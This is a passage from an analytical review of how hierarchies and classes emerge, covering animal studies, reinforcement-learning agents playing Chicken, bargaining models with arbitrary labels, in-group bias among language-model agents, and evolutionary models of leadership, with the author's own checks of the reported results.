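The experiments also count against a simple loser effect. Fish that had lost earlier lost 87% of their later contests in isolated pairs but only 59% in groups of four, a rate not significantly different from chance. The species had no winner effect. So a Bonabeau-style model can produce a realistic-looking hierarchy by a mechanism that these fish don't seem to use in groups.

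Chase and Lindquist propose two rules taken from observations of hens: every pair interacts, and loops turn into linear orders much faster than linear orders turn into loops. Simulated groups that follow these rules have linear orders most of the time, with brief interruptions, as real hens do. About half of the 14 hen groups had a loop at some point in 12 hours of observation. But the second rule nearly builds in the result it is meant to explain, since a group that quickly removes its loops will be linear most of the time.

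Newer evidence from mice suggests a larger role for individual attributes. Reinwald, Ghanayem and colleagues (2026), in *Individual differences drive social hierarchies in male mouse societies*, housed 79 male mice in groups of nine or ten for about three weeks at a time and changed the groups between rounds. When two mice met head-on in one of the two tubes connecting the parts of the enclosure, sensors recorded which one backed out. The mice's dominance scores in their first and second groups had a correlation of 0.57.

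That is at least as high as the correlations between different weeks in the same group, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.54. Changing companions therefore seems to have disturbed the ranks very little, although weekly scores are noisier because they rest on fewer contests. Heavier mice also lost less often. However, the researchers had deliberately made the mice familiar with one another by rotating them through shared cages, so some of the stability could come from remembered relationships, whereas the fish had been apart long enough to forget theirs.

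### Six learners playing Chicken

Unlike the fish and mice, the agents that Rachum and colleagues trained all had the same abilities. They played a game called Chicken Coop. In each round, the program divides six agents into random pairs, and each agent chooses to play hawk, which means pressing its claim, or dove, which means giving way. The payoffs to an agent are:

| | Opponent plays dove | Opponent plays hawk |
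|---|---|---|
| Agent plays dove | 0 | −2 |
| Agent plays hawk | 5 | −10 |

Each agent sees only its opponent's index number, with no record of earlier rounds or information about how other pairs behaved. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, updates each agent's separate neural network after every 512 rounds. The reward is the agent's own payoff, with nothing extra for rank.

Rachum and colleagues counted one agent as dominant over another if its rate of playing hawk when the two met was more than 55 percentage points higher than the other's. In the sample populations they plotted, every pair ended up with one agent dominant. The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies, 17 of which contained loops. Most of the hierarchies appeared in only one population, and the most common appeared in three.

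Once a pair has settled, neither agent has a reason to switch. A subordinate that switches to hawk gets −10 instead of −2, and a dominant agent that switches to dove gets 0 instead of 5. In preliminary runs with faster learning, however, agents held a rank for a while and then moved to another.

To test whether agents need to recognise one another, the researchers added noise by replacing the opponent's number with a random one in some rounds. They raised the share of noisy rounds from zero to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained ten populations at each setting. The gap between the two agents' hawk rates in each pair shrank as the noise increased.

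The transplant test put trained agents into groups of untrained newcomers, which took the remaining index numbers. The researchers checked whether the relations among the newcomers matched those among the agents that had previously held their numbers. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median match was 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A comparison with real mice is less convincing. In both 30 simulated populations of twelve agents and 20 groups of twelve male mice, the top and bottom ranks were the least likely to be part of a loop. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that made the simulation most similar to the mice. Almost any mostly linear group would probably show this pattern too, because its top and bottom members have close rivals on only one side.

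### What the payoffs settle in advance

Chicken has an equal outcome, but it isn't stable. Suppose an agent's opponent plays hawk with probability q. Playing hawk then earns the agent 5 − 15q on average, and playing dove earns −2q. These payoffs are equal when q is 5/13, or about 38%. If both agents play hawk 5/13 of the time, neither can gain by changing, and each earns an average of −10/13, or about −0.77.

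If one agent then becomes slightly more hawkish, dove becomes the better choice for the other. The more often the other plays dove, the more the first agent gains from playing hawk. Eventually the first agent always plays hawk and the other always plays dove, with payoffs of 5 and −2. The subordinate is worse off than in the equal outcome, but the pair's average payoff rises from −0.77 to 1.5.

If both always played dove, each would get 0, but either could then get 5 by switching to hawk. Taking turns as the hawk would be fairer and would give each an average of 1.5. A 2017 study by Sebastian Grueneisen and Michael Tomasello found that children in a repeated dilemma used both turn-taking and dominance. Agents in Chicken Coop cannot take turns because they don't know what happened in the last round and have no shared signal for whose turn it is. Within a pair, only the two ranked outcomes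 are stable.

The setup therefore forces inequality within each pair. Giving the agents memory of the previous round would be informative, because they could then take turns, and dominance would no longer be the only way to avoid damaging clashes.

### What learning added

All 32,768 ways to settle which agent dominates in each of the 15 pairs are stable, because no agent can gain by changing how it treats any opponent. The payoffs therefore do not require a linear hierarchy. In a perfectly linear one, the agents earn average payoffs of 5, 3.6, 2.2, 0.8, −0.6 and −2 from top to bottom. In the most balanced arrangements, three agents each dominate three others and earn 2.2, while the other three each dominate two and earn 0.8.

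There are 2,640 such balanced arrangements and only 720 linear ones. Yet about 94% of the populations were linear, compared with the 2.2% that coin tosses would produce. (The 17 hierarchies with loops probably came from about 17 populations, because so many such hierarchies are possible that the same one would rarely recur.) Some inequality within each pair was unavoidable, but most of the inequality that arose across the group was avoidable.

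The explanation must lie in how the agents learn, because a round between A and B has no effect on the payoffs when A meets C. The most likely source is the single neural network that each agent uses for all five opponents. An update that makes an agent more hawkish towards one opponent will tend to make it more hawkish towards the others too, so an agent that does well against B becomes bolder with C. This is a winner effect, but it would come from learning instead of from a rule that raises the winner's odds.

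The transplant test supports this explanation. Rachum and colleagues describe the experienced agents as enforcers who punish any subordinate that plays hawk against them. But an experienced agent takes part only in its own rounds, so it can't punish newcomers for how they treat each other. If the newcomers learned about each opponent separately, the old order should not have influenced how they treated each other.

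The result makes sense if agents apply what they learn from one opponent to others. The experienced agents give way to a newcomer with a high-ranking number, which makes it bolder in general, and attack a newcomer with a low-ranking number, which makes it more timid. Two experienced agents can sort newcomers into only three groups: above both, between them, and below both. On average, half of the pairs of newcomers fall into the same group, and chance has to decide the order within those pairs.

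If the experienced agents determined all the other relations, the median match would be five out of six, or 83%. The reported 80% presumably also means five out of six, since there are only six relations among four newcomers. A more direct test would give each agent a separate memory for each opponent, so that lessons from one opponent could not carry over to another, and loops should then become common.

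The noise test also needs care because inequality can persist even when agents can't recognise each other. Each agent then has to use the same hawk rate against all opponents, but that rate can differ between agents. Suppose two of the six always play hawk and four always play dove. A hawk earns 2 on average and would earn −0.4 as a dove, while a dove earns −0.8 and would earn −1 as a hawk. Nobody gains by switching, so the group can remain divided into two classes.

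Recognition therefore seems necessary for a ladder of six ranks, but not for inequality. The noise test measured the gap between hawk rates, which does not distinguish well between a weaker ladder and a split into hawks and doves. An average gap of about half could mean that all the relations had weakened, or that eight of the 15 pairs consisted of a hawk and a dove while the other seven had no gap.

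### Agents with something to discover

Chicken Coop has no differences in strength for agents to learn about, though other models of learned dominance usually do. Olof Leimar's 2021 model, SocDom, combines reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that copies the more successful agents' traits into the next generation. Rachum and colleagues consider its results similar to theirs, though Leimar aimed to reproduce the behaviour of real animals, while they wanted to find the simplest conditions that would produce a hierarchy.

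*Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) describes the successor to SocDom, in which agents learn whether to be aggressive or submissive towards each opponent. Their rewards and penalties depend on relative fighting ability, and fights cause damage that reduces an agent's effective ability. An agent that attacks a stronger opponent therefore tends to learn that it was a mistake, so the hierarchy can reflect differences in ability that existed before the first fight. The speed of learning is among the traits that evolve in this model, whereas Chicken Coop's designers set it by hand.

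People seem to form hierarchies whether or not they know one another's capabilities at the start. Rachum and colleagues cite experiments by Wojtek Przepiorka and colleagues, who found this in a version of Chicken in which the players had different capabilities.

Rachum and colleagues published a revised version of their study in a 2025 conference volume. Their suggested extensions include testing other learning algorithms and adding a penalty for holding a high rank. Not all later work on hierarchy among reinforcement learners is comparable. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* studies agents that share a goal and push a box together. It measures hierarchy by how strongly each agent's actions depend on the states of the others, not by who yields to whom.

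### Did chance choose the leaders?

Rachum and colleagues describe the assignment of agents to ranks as arbitrary, and their totals allow a rough check. With about 283 linear populations and 720 equally likely orders, some orders should repeat by chance. The expected number of distinct ones is

720 × (1 − (719/720)^283) ≈ 234

with a standard deviation of about 5. The actual number was 231. About five orders should also have appeared in three populations each, and the chance that none would appear more often is a little over one half. That fits the reported maximum of three.

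A strong bias would have clearly reduced the number of distinct orders, but a mild one would barely change it. If the same agent had come first every time, only 120 linear orders would have been possible, and about 109 would have appeared. If one agent came first in a quarter of the populations instead of a sixth, the expected number of distinct orders would drop only from 234 to 232. Counting how often each agent finished first would be a better test. Without a bias, each should do so in about 47 of the 283 populations, while the favoured agent in the mild case would do so in about 71.

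The evidence so far suggests that chance determined each agent's rank, except in the transplant test. No agent had more strength, information or authority than another, and the ranks varied about as much as random assignment would predict. In the transplant test, newcomers inherited the rank associated with their index number, because the experienced agents already treated that number as high- or low-ranking.

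Chance could have influenced which agents became dominant through their starting weights or during training. The program gives each neural network random starting weights, so some agents begin slightly more hawkish than others. In an idealised pair that learns smoothly and without noise, that small difference grows from the first step, and the agent that started more hawkish always ends up dominant. In the actual simulation, random pairings and random choices during training could overturn an early lead.

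Researchers could separate these explanations by repeatedly resetting the six networks from the fish experiment to their starting weights and retraining them with different random pairings. If the old order returned nearly every time, small, unintended advantages in the starting weights would have determined the ranks.

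## Classes from arbitrary labels in bargaining

The payoffs in Chicken force each pair into unequal roles, but when agents bargain over a divisible prize, an even split can be stable. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, used such a bargaining game to ask whether a population that starts without norms or classes can divide into a richer and a poorer group.

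### Answering what one remembers

Two agents each claim 30% (low), 50% (medium) or 70% (high) of a pie. Each gets its claim if the two claims total at most 100%, and otherwise both get nothing. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent whose claim is on the left.

| | Other claims low | Other claims medium | Other claims high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30, 30 | 30, 50 | 30, 70 |
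| Medium | 50, 30 | 50, 50 | 0, 0 |
| High | 70, 30 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The program pairs agents at random. Each remembers what a fixed number of its most recent opponents claimed, and assumes that the next one will make each claim equally often. It then picks the claim with the highest expected payoff, except that with a small probability ε it picks at random. If p_L and p_M are the remembered shares of low and medium claims, the expected payoffs are:

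- low: 30
- medium: 50(p_L + p_M)
- high: 70p_L

Poza, Villafáñez and Pajares, in *Impact of tag recognition in economic decisions*, give the example of an agent whose last five opponents claimed 30, 30, 50, 70 and 30. Claiming 30 earns 30 for certain. Claiming 50 succeeds against four of the five, so it earns 50 × 4/5 = 40 on average, and claiming 70 succeeds against three, so it earns 70 × 3/5 = 42. The agent therefore claims 70. If one of the remembered 30s had been a 50, claiming 70 would have earned only 28 on average, and the agent would have claimed 50.

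The equal split is stable because an agent whose remembered opponents all claimed medium expects 50 from claiming medium, 30 from low and nothing from high. It changes its claim only if more than 40% of its remembered opponents claimed high, or if low claims outnumber medium ones by more than 2.5 to 1. Occasional random choices rarely change the mix of remembered claims that much.

### Stuck between high and low

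When the agents look alike, the equal split is the only norm that can sustain itself without noise. But a population can also fall into what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which nearly everyone claims high or low. A medium claim is never the best choice for an agent that has never faced one. It would get nothing against opponents that claim high, and only 50 against those that claim low, when a high claim would get 70.

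In one run with 100 agents, this state lasted more than a billion periods. Agents received about a quarter of the pie on average, half of what an equal split would have given them. The state is wasteful, but it isn't a hierarchy, because agents keep switching between high and low claims.

Only random choices can bring medium claims back. Each one fills a single place in one agent's memory and eventually drops out, so the population changes only when many occur close together. Longer memories and larger populations require more of them, and the average wait grows exponentially with both. With ten agents and ε at 10%, the wait exceeded 100,000 periods when agents remembered 13 opponents and was around a million when they remembered 18. The wait is shorter when agents choose randomly more often.

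Mathematical results show that this type of model tends towards equality in the very long run if memories are long, the population is much larger than the memory length and random choices are rare. But a society may not last long enough to get there. If the chance of escaping inequality is one in a million per period, a society that lasts 1,000 periods has about a 0.1% chance of escaping it.

### What a meaningless label changes

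Axtell and colleagues then made half the agents dark and half light. Colour was unrelated to ability, but agents kept separate records of how dark and light opponents had behaved. They show four runs, each from a different random starting state, with 50 agents of each colour, a memory of 20 and ε at 20%.

In one run, agents split equally both within and between the groups. In another, the groups split equally with each other, but the light agents remained fractious among themselves. Classes appeared in the other two runs, where dark agents claimed high and light agents claimed low when they bargained with each other. The dark agents split equally among themselves in both of these runs, but the light agents did so in only one.

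A small imbalance in memory can start the process. Suppose a light agent remembers 20 dark opponents, of which seven claimed high, seven medium and six low. A medium claim is then worth 32.5 on average, which beats the guaranteed 30 from claiming low. If the agent instead remembers nine high, six medium and five low, a medium claim is worth only 27.5, so it claims low. Dark agents that meet many such opponents learn to claim high, which gives light agents more reason to claim low. Every agent makes its best reply, and none dislikes the other colour.

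O'Connor (2025) describes labels as a "symmetry breaker". Two identical strangers have no way to agree on which of them should claim high, but a dark and a light stranger can follow the rule that dark gets more. Recognising individuals allowed six ranks in Chicken Coop, while recognising only two colours allows at most two ranks between groups, however many agents there are.

In meetings between the groups, dark agents get 70 and light agents 30. But about half of all meetings are within a group, so if both groups split evenly among themselves, the overall averages are about 60 and 40, ignoring mistakes. The Gini coefficient is then only 0.10, even though dark agents get the larger share in every meeting between the groups.

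A light agent stops claiming low only if at least 13 of its last 20 dark opponents claimed less than high, or at least nine claimed low. A dark agent switches more easily, because medium becomes its best reply if six of its last 20 light opponents claimed medium and the rest low. At ε = 20%, a light agent claims medium by mistake once in 15 choices, so the chance that a dark agent's memory contains enough of these mistakes to change its claim is only about 0.2%. One such change barely affects the light agents' memories. Leaving the equal split takes at least nine mistaken claims out of 20, which helps explain why equality lasts longest in theory.

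Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long the classes last, because escapes from them were too rare to study, even with ten agents of each colour and memories of ten. The waiting times above are for the fractious state, and the classes seem to last even longer.

### Starting memories, payoffs and group size

The rules favour neither dark nor light agents, so starting memories and later luck must decide which group dominates. Axtell and colleagues show one run of each outcome but don't report how often each occurs, and replications leave those frequencies uncertain. Poza, Villafáñez and colleagues (2011), in *New Insights on the Emergence of Classes Model*, reproduced the classes with ten agents of each colour. In their companion study, however, discrimination did not appear until they changed the rule so that agents responded only to the most common claim in memory.

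If an agent's memory contains equal numbers of the three claims, a medium claim is worth 33.3, a low one 30 and a high one 23.3. Random starting memories therefore slightly favor equality. Axtell and colleagues removed this bias in one example by scattering the starting memories around the mix at which all three claims are worth the same, about 43% low, 17% medium and 40% high.

Poza and colleagues also started the agents with almost no memory and let it grow. These populations drifted towards the fractious state first and took longer to reach equality. When there was little noise, they tended to get stuck there. The researchers still conclude that initial conditions are irrelevant in the long run. That is reasonable for a simulation that can run indefinitely, but starting memories can determine what happens within a realistic period.

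The effect of the payoffs also depends on the starting state. Agents take longer to escape a fractious state when the high and low claims are further apart. With claims of 95 and 5, an agent must remember nearly as many medium claims as low ones before claiming medium earns more than claiming high, compared with only 40% as many when the claims are 70 and 30. But the companion study found that a larger low claim slowed the approach to equality, apparently in runs that started from random memories. Once the low claim exceeds 33.3, it is the best reply to an even mix of the three claims, so agents become cautious first.

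Unequal group sizes may also matter. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2019) examines how being in a minority can become a bargaining disadvantage. If 10 of 100 agents are light and the rest are dark, 91% of a light agent's meetings are with dark agents, but only 10% of a dark agent's are with light ones. Light agents therefore learn about dark agents much faster than dark agents learn about them, and may settle into accommodating dark agents before dark agents have adapted to them.

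### Fixed neighbours, wealth and mobility

Oliveira (2023), in *The emergence of social inequality*, replaced random pairing with fixed networks of 120 agents that bargain only with their neighbours. Two neighbours bargain over a pie of ten slices, and the size of the pie is their combined wealth. Each agent claims between one and ten slices and makes the same claim to all its neighbours. Agents learn by Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns. Wealth stays fixed for the first 1,000 of 3,000 iterations, and after that an agent's wealth is its estimate of what its best claim earns.

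In the "round table" version, every agent has two neighbours and a starting wealth of 1. Over 100 runs, the agents learned to use about 98% of the available wealth, but almost all ended with between 0.4 and 1.5. With equal wealth, everyone claiming five slices would have been stable, so avoidable inequality seems to have arisen without any labels. Fixed neighbours probably have the same effect as labels here, since an agent that keeps meeting the same cautious neighbours can learn to claim more.

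Agents in Oliveira's hexagonal networks start out in different wealth classes. In the version with twelve classes, starting wealth runs from 1 to 12, and agents bargain with others of similar wealth. With four classes, the differences in average wealth disappeared by the end, but with six or twelve, the classes that started richer also finished richer. Splitting a joint pie evenly transfers wealth from the richer bargainer to the poorer one, so societies with fewer classes could equalise. In those with more classes, the poorest agents did not bargain directly with the richest.

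Oliveira then added social mobility by sorting the agents by estimated wealth in every iteration and moving the richest into the top positions. He concludes that mobility made the class system more robust. Each class's average final wealth was not statistically different from the average without mobility, but wealth varied less within each class. Part of this reduced variation is automatic, because sorting any population by wealth groups people of similar wealth together, and Oliveira acknowledges a selection effect. The finding that mobility did not close the wealth gaps between classes is firmer.

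Below the top class, agents were more likely to rise than to fall, but the falls were larger. Of the agents that began with a wealth of 1, 77% finished at about 1 and 23% at about 2. Agents that started with a wealth of 5 to 12 had about a 1% chance of finishing at the bottom.

A further version gave the classes different abilities to use what they learned. Agents in the top three classes chose at random 5% of the time, while those in the bottom three always chose at random. The rich gained a little and the poorest lost heavily. Oliveira interprets the result as an equilibrium that the poor accept because they have a better chance of moving up within the lower classes. But the agents have no way to refuse it, and those in the bottom classes can't act on anything they learn. That handicap was built into the model, so their losses are not evidence that learning alone produces exclusion.

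### Kappa and Tilon

Agents in the models above start with no view of what a label means, but language-model agents may already have one. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, tested six families of models trained to follow instructions: Qwen3, Falcon, OLMo, Llama, Mistral and Gemma. The models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model.

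Each simulation had 20 agents, split evenly between two groups called Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose to compliment it, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. The program kept a score from 0 to 1 for each agent's trust in every other agent, starting at 0.5. A compliment raised both agents' trust in each other by 0.15, while a neutral response left it unchanged. The prompts included these scores and a summary of earlier interactions. Lee ran each model family with 20 random seeds in each of three conditions, for a total of 360 simulations.

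With partners' labels hidden, agents' average trust in their own group and in the other group differed by less than 0.008 in all six model families. With labels visible, agents in every family trusted their own group more, by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3). They mostly gave more compliments or cooperation to their own group and more neutral responses to the other, and did not become more hostile. Between 34% and 80% of the effect remained when agents saw only the labels of the two agents in the current meeting, and not those of everyone in the trust list.

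For the scarcity condition, Lee limited each agent to two acts of cooperation or alliance offers in every ten of its turns. This did not significantly increase the bias in any model family, and in several the bias fell, for example from 0.100 to 0.062 for Qwen3 and from 0.033 to 0.009 for Llama. Llama agents rarely used the limited actions anyway. They gave compliments on about 93% of turns, up from about 85%, which left fewer neutral responses to direct at the other group. Compliments remained unlimited, so the condition is a weak test of competition for something agents need.

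### Learned in the simulation or brought to it?

Lee attributes the bias to the human text the models were trained on, and most of the evidence fits that explanation. In Axtell and colleagues' model, a label gets its meaning from the history of a particular run, so either group can become dominant. Lee's agents had no comparable reason to learn to favor their own group, but all six model families did so on average.

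They also had little time to learn. With 190 possible pairs and 500 turns, each pair met fewer than three times on average. One Qwen3 agent said it stayed neutral "Since we are from rival groups and have no prior interaction". The prompt didn't mention any rivalry, so that idea must have come from the model.

The bias grew throughout each simulation, but that isn't evidence of learning. Lee also ran a simulation without language models, in which agents had a fixed preference for complimenting their own group. A preference of ten percentage points produced a trust gap of 0.119 after 500 turns, only because the effects of the compliments accumulated.

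The models might also have used the labels because the prompt seemed to call for it. Lee tried a prompt that explicitly described competition between the groups, and in four of the six model families the standardised effect was smaller than with the neutral prompt. He takes this as evidence against simple obedience to the prompt. But under the explicit prompt, three of those four families gave compliments on 98–99% of turns, which left little room to treat the groups differently. Experiments on authority among language-model agents also have not ruled out imitation of human text as an explanation.

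A cleaner test would record each agent's first choice, before it has any memories, and then give some agents a history of kind treatment by the other group and unkind treatment by their own. If those agents still favoured their own group, their initial bias would be stronger than the effect of that experience.

These simulations measured favouritism rather than rank, although Lee writes of a social hierarchy that will grow without anyone designing it. Each group favoured its own members, and with ten agents in each, neither had a built-in advantage. A split of 15 and five might give the larger group one. Its members would meet fellow members in 74% of their encounters, compared with 21% for the smaller group, and would probably receive more compliments and trust.

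## Leaders and followers when ability is inherited

The agents in Chicken Coop and in the bargaining models learn from experience. In another family of models, agents inherit their traits and never learn, and the population changes because some agents leave more offspring than others. These models can't show what learning does, but researchers can use them to separate the differences a population starts with from those that keep arising later.

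Mao and Tino varied the two independently in their simulation of food-gathering groups. They conclude that new variation matters much more than starting differences.

### From the stronger parent to the speaker's place

Each founder's ability is a random draw from a bell curve centred on 100, and a parameter c sets how wide the curve is. When two agents reproduce, the child's ability before mutation is

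0.9 × (stronger parent's ability) + 0.1 × (average of both parents)

which works out as 95% of the stronger parent's ability plus 5% of the weaker one's. Parents with abilities of 100 and 104 have a child with 103.8. With some probability, a mutation then adds or subtracts a random amount whose typical size is u. The child keeps the result for life.

An agent that runs low on energy forages with two idle neighbours if there is food nearby. For an agent with ability αᵢ, the chance of becoming the group's speaker is

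e^(βαᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(βαⱼ)

where β sets how strongly the rule favours ability. Only the gaps between abilities matter. If β is 1 and one member is a single point above the other two, that member speaks 58% of the time. Had the chances been proportional to ability, 101 against 100 and 100 would have given it 33.6%, barely more than an equal chance. Mao and Tino chose the exponential rule because it responds to small gaps.

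Ability makes little difference to the food shares. An agent's share is proportional to 1 + dαᵢ, where d is larger when the speaker is more able than the listeners. With abilities of 102, 100 and 100, the most able agent gets 33.8% of the food whether d is 1 or 1,000, because a two-point gap is small next to abilities of about 100. Ranks must therefore arise mostly from the speaker rule and reproduction.

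Mao and Tino ran each combination of c and u 20 times for 30,000 steps. They calculated trophic incoherence, which is 0 for a perfectly layered network, from the record of who had listened to whom. With u at 0.1 or below, average incoherence stayed above 0.9 for every initial spread they tried. With u at about 0.5, some runs became ordered, some became ordered and then partly lost that order, and some never changed. With u at 1 or 2, incoherence was low and varied little between runs.

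Mao and Tino's cut-off of 0.45 for a stable hierarchy applies to the median of the 20 runs, and the middle half of the runs must also fall within 0.05 of one another. This criterion measures agreement between runs and doesn't require the same agents to stay on top. They could not do so for long, because the risk of death starts to climb at an age of ten steps, but the layered pattern persists as agents are replaced. Mao and Tino did not trace whether the leaders' descendants inherit the top positions.

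### Do starting differences matter less?

The comparison favours mutation because founders' differences enter only once, while mutation adds new ones in every generation. The inheritance rule steadily removes differences from both sources. If abilities follow a bell curve and agents pair at random, one generation of inheritance without mutation shrinks the spread by about 20%, so ten generations leave roughly a tenth of it. Agents live so briefly that 30,000 steps probably cover many hundreds of generations, so the final measurement could hardly depend on c.

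The size of mutations relative to the founders' differences in ability also matters. In the trajectory that Mao and Tino present as representative, c, which sets the spread of the founders' abilities, is 0.05, and u, which sets the size of mutations, is 1. Their notation doesn't make clear whether c is the standard deviation or the variance, so typical mutations were either 20 or about 4.5 times as large as typical differences among the founders.

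The paper gives no value for β, the strength of the speaker rule. Doubling β has the same effect on the choice of speaker as doubling every gap in ability. The transition between 0.5 and 1 therefore depends on both mutation size and β, and it should occur at smaller mutations if β is much larger.

A rough calculation suggests why there is a transition. If every child mutated, inheritance and mutation would balance when the standard deviation of ability was about 1.7u. With β at 1, an agent one standard deviation above two equal partners would then speak 37% of the time if u were 0.1, 54% if it were 0.5 and 73% if it were 1. When mutations are small, the agents are so alike that the speaker is chosen almost at random, and no lasting order can form. This part of the result was nearly certain in advance, because a rule that selects leaders by ability needs differences in ability.

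The paper also reports a finding that is hard to reconcile with its claim that starting differences mainly affect the early phase. In preliminary checks, removing the initial differences prevented low incoherence, just as removing mutation did. But large mutations should recreate the missing spread within a few generations.

The results still support a narrower claim, that a one-time difference in ability fades when families mix, so a hierarchy of ability lasts only if there is a source of new differences. A fairer comparison would make the differences among founders and those from mutations equally large, measure incoherence after five generations as well as at the end, and repeat the experiment for several values of β.

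### Leaders drawn by lot

*An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) examines how early farming societies became unequal. Ability plays no part in the model, which starts with 50 leaderless groups of about 20 members each. Agents inherit a preference for or against having a leader, and in each generation the program picks a group's leader at random from the members who want one.

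Agents also inherit the share of any surplus they would keep as leader and the largest share they would let a leader keep. If the leader took more than a follower's child tolerates, the child leaves for another group chosen at random. It dies on the way with a probability equal to the cost of leaving.

The model assumes that having a leader makes a group more likely to produce a surplus. A group of n agents produces one with probability e^(−γn), where γ in the main setting is 0.1 without a leader and 0.01 with one. A group of 20 therefore succeeds 14% of the time without a leader and 82% of the time with one. For a group of 80, the figures are 0.03% and 45%.

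A leader shares part of the surplus, which raises the number of agents the group can support, and keeps the rest, which raises its own birth rate. Having more children also raises the chance that one of them is drawn as the next leader, so a family can keep the leadership without being better at anything.

Agents that preferred to have a leader took over the population. Groups grew to about 80 members with a leader, compared with around 40 without one. When leaving a group carried no risk of death, followers evolved to leave readily and leaders evolved to share a large fraction of the surplus. When a fifth of those who left died, followers tolerated greedier leaders and leaders kept more of the surplus. Powers and Lehmann found the same trend across the full range of death rates. Followers of greedy leaders could still do better than leaderless agents, because groups with a leader produced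 a surplus more often, which could make up for the followers' smaller share.

The penalty for leaving a group thus determined how despotic leaders became, and leaders' usefulness determined whether groups had them. When γ was 0.02 for leaderless groups, a group of 20 succeeded 67% of the time without a leader, and hierarchy did not spread, with or without a penalty for leaving. Whether hierarchies lasted also depended on group growth, because a large group with a leader crowds out leaderless agents living in the same place, which makes it hard to return to leaderless groups. When the surplus added little to group size, hierarchies formed and then collapsed.

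Powers explained the result to Live Science, in *Origins of Hierarchy*, by contrasting hunter-gatherers, who can leave a would-be despot during the night, with Egyptian farmers surrounded by desert. The published study adds that early states arose more readily in Peru's narrow farming valleys than in the open Amazon basin. Anthropologists had already used the Peruvian case to argue that geographical barriers produce states, so it illustrates the prediction but is not an independent test of it.

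### Why equals take so long to agree

Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, tried to derive the advantage of leaders from how groups reach decisions. Each agent starts with a random opinion between 0 and 1 and has a level of influence, α. In each discussion, one agent, chosen with probability proportional to α⁴, speaks to 30 others. Each listener then closes a fraction of the gap between its opinion and the speaker's. That fraction is the speaker's influence minus the listener's, with a minimum of 1%. The group counts as having agreed once the standard deviation of its opinions falls below 0.05.

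In a group of equals, each listener moves by 1%. The standard deviation starts at about 0.29, so each agent has to listen about 175 times. Since a speaker reaches 30 agents at once, a group of N agents needs about 175(N − 1)/30 discussions, or about 5,800 for a group of 1,000.

When one agent has an influence of 0.75 and the rest have 0.25, listeners move halfway towards the leader's opinion each time it speaks. In a group of 31, the leader speaks 73% of the time, and three of its speeches are enough for the group to agree. Perret and colleagues repeated the simulation 100 times at each group size, up to 1,000 agents. With a single leader, discussions were shorter and lengthened less as the group grew. With several leaders, the length varied widely because they could pull their followers in different directions.

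Leaders don't need better information to help a group agree faster. But much of the disadvantage of equality comes from the rule that agents persuade each other only if they differ in influence. If equals moved halfway towards the speaker instead of 1% of the way, a group of 1,000 would agree after about 230 discussions. Larger groups would still take longer to agree, but a leader would save them much less time.

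In the second part of the study, influence passes from parent to child with occasional mutations. Long discussions reduce what a group produces, and agents whose original opinions were close to the final decision get more of the output. At the default setting, an agent whose opinion matched the decision exactly receives a third more than one whose opinion was half the scale away from it. Fifty groups of 50 agents started with random levels of influence. In 32 runs of 10,000 generations each, the groups grew much larger and divided into a few agents with high influence and many with low influence.

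Perret and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which leaders allow a group to grow and growth makes leaders more valuable, so group size is both a cause and a result of hierarchy in these runs. Only the first part of the study fixes group size in advance, and that part measures how quickly groups agree without letting influence evolve. The results exclude the first 5,000 generations to limit the effect of initial conditions, so we cannot tell from them whether unequal starting influence would speed up or prevent the division into leaders and followers.

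Hierarchy did not evolve when speakers could reach many listeners at once or when delay cost the group little. Frequent migration also prevented it under moderate time pressure, because followers' children then often left before they could benefit from the group's growth. Hierarchy also disappeared when influence brought too large a share of the output, because influential agents then had so many more children that high influence became common and too few followers remained.

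*Playing the political game* (Powers, Perret and Currie, 2023) compares agents whose influence could evolve with agents whose influence was fixed. The agents used the same kind of discussion to decide how much of their common output to spend on punishing members who contributed nothing. When influence could evolve, 91% of agents cooperated and the average group had 147 members. When every agent had a fixed influence of 0.5, 14% cooperated and the average group had 28 members. However, the agents with equal influence were all bound by the 1% rule.

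In other settings, where opinions needed to be only roughly similar before the group settled, cooperation and large groups evolved without hierarchy. Cooperative rules also evolved without hierarchy when discussion placed no burden on the group. The pressure towards hierarchy came from the burden of reaching agreement, which increases with group size.

Cooperation failed at the other extreme, when opinions had to be almost identical. The long discussions brought the rules closer to the leaders' preferences, and followers' preferences had so little effect that natural selection hardly acted on them. Groups ended up spending too little on punishment. Powers and colleagues attribute this to losing the judgement of the majority.

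Group size might also promote hierarchy without any collective decisions. *Small group size promotes more egalitarian societies* reports that larger groups have more hawks and more conflict in a hawk-dove game, a relative of Chicken. The two explanations make different predictions. Letting a large group agree instantly should keep it egalitarian if slow decisions are the cause of hierarchy, but it should not reduce the number of hawks.

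### When wealth buys influence

Powers and colleagues name wealth as one source of influence, but agents in their model inherit influence directly. *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist power structures* (Bryden, Silverman and Powers, 2022) studies how unequal relationships between individuals affect leadership. Groups in its model could have no leader, a succession of leaders or a single long-term one. Where leaders succeeded one another, they could go from rich to poor as others replaced them. The paper links the historical shift towards lasting leaders to food storage and weapons, which can let one person control large quantities of resources.

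*Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) uses a trade-and-conquest game whose rules convert wealth into power by giving a richer player's tokens more effect. Twenty players receive the same number of tokens each round and can keep them, give them to others or use them to attack and steal. The players use 100 variants of an algorithm, not language models. Together the variants approximate how people play, and preliminary training runs favour those that made a player richer.

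An institution is an additional player that collects fees, punishes attacks on its members and redistributes what remains. It begins with no wealth and becomes powerful only if others pay it. There is no vote, so its power depends on its supporters' wealth as well as their number.

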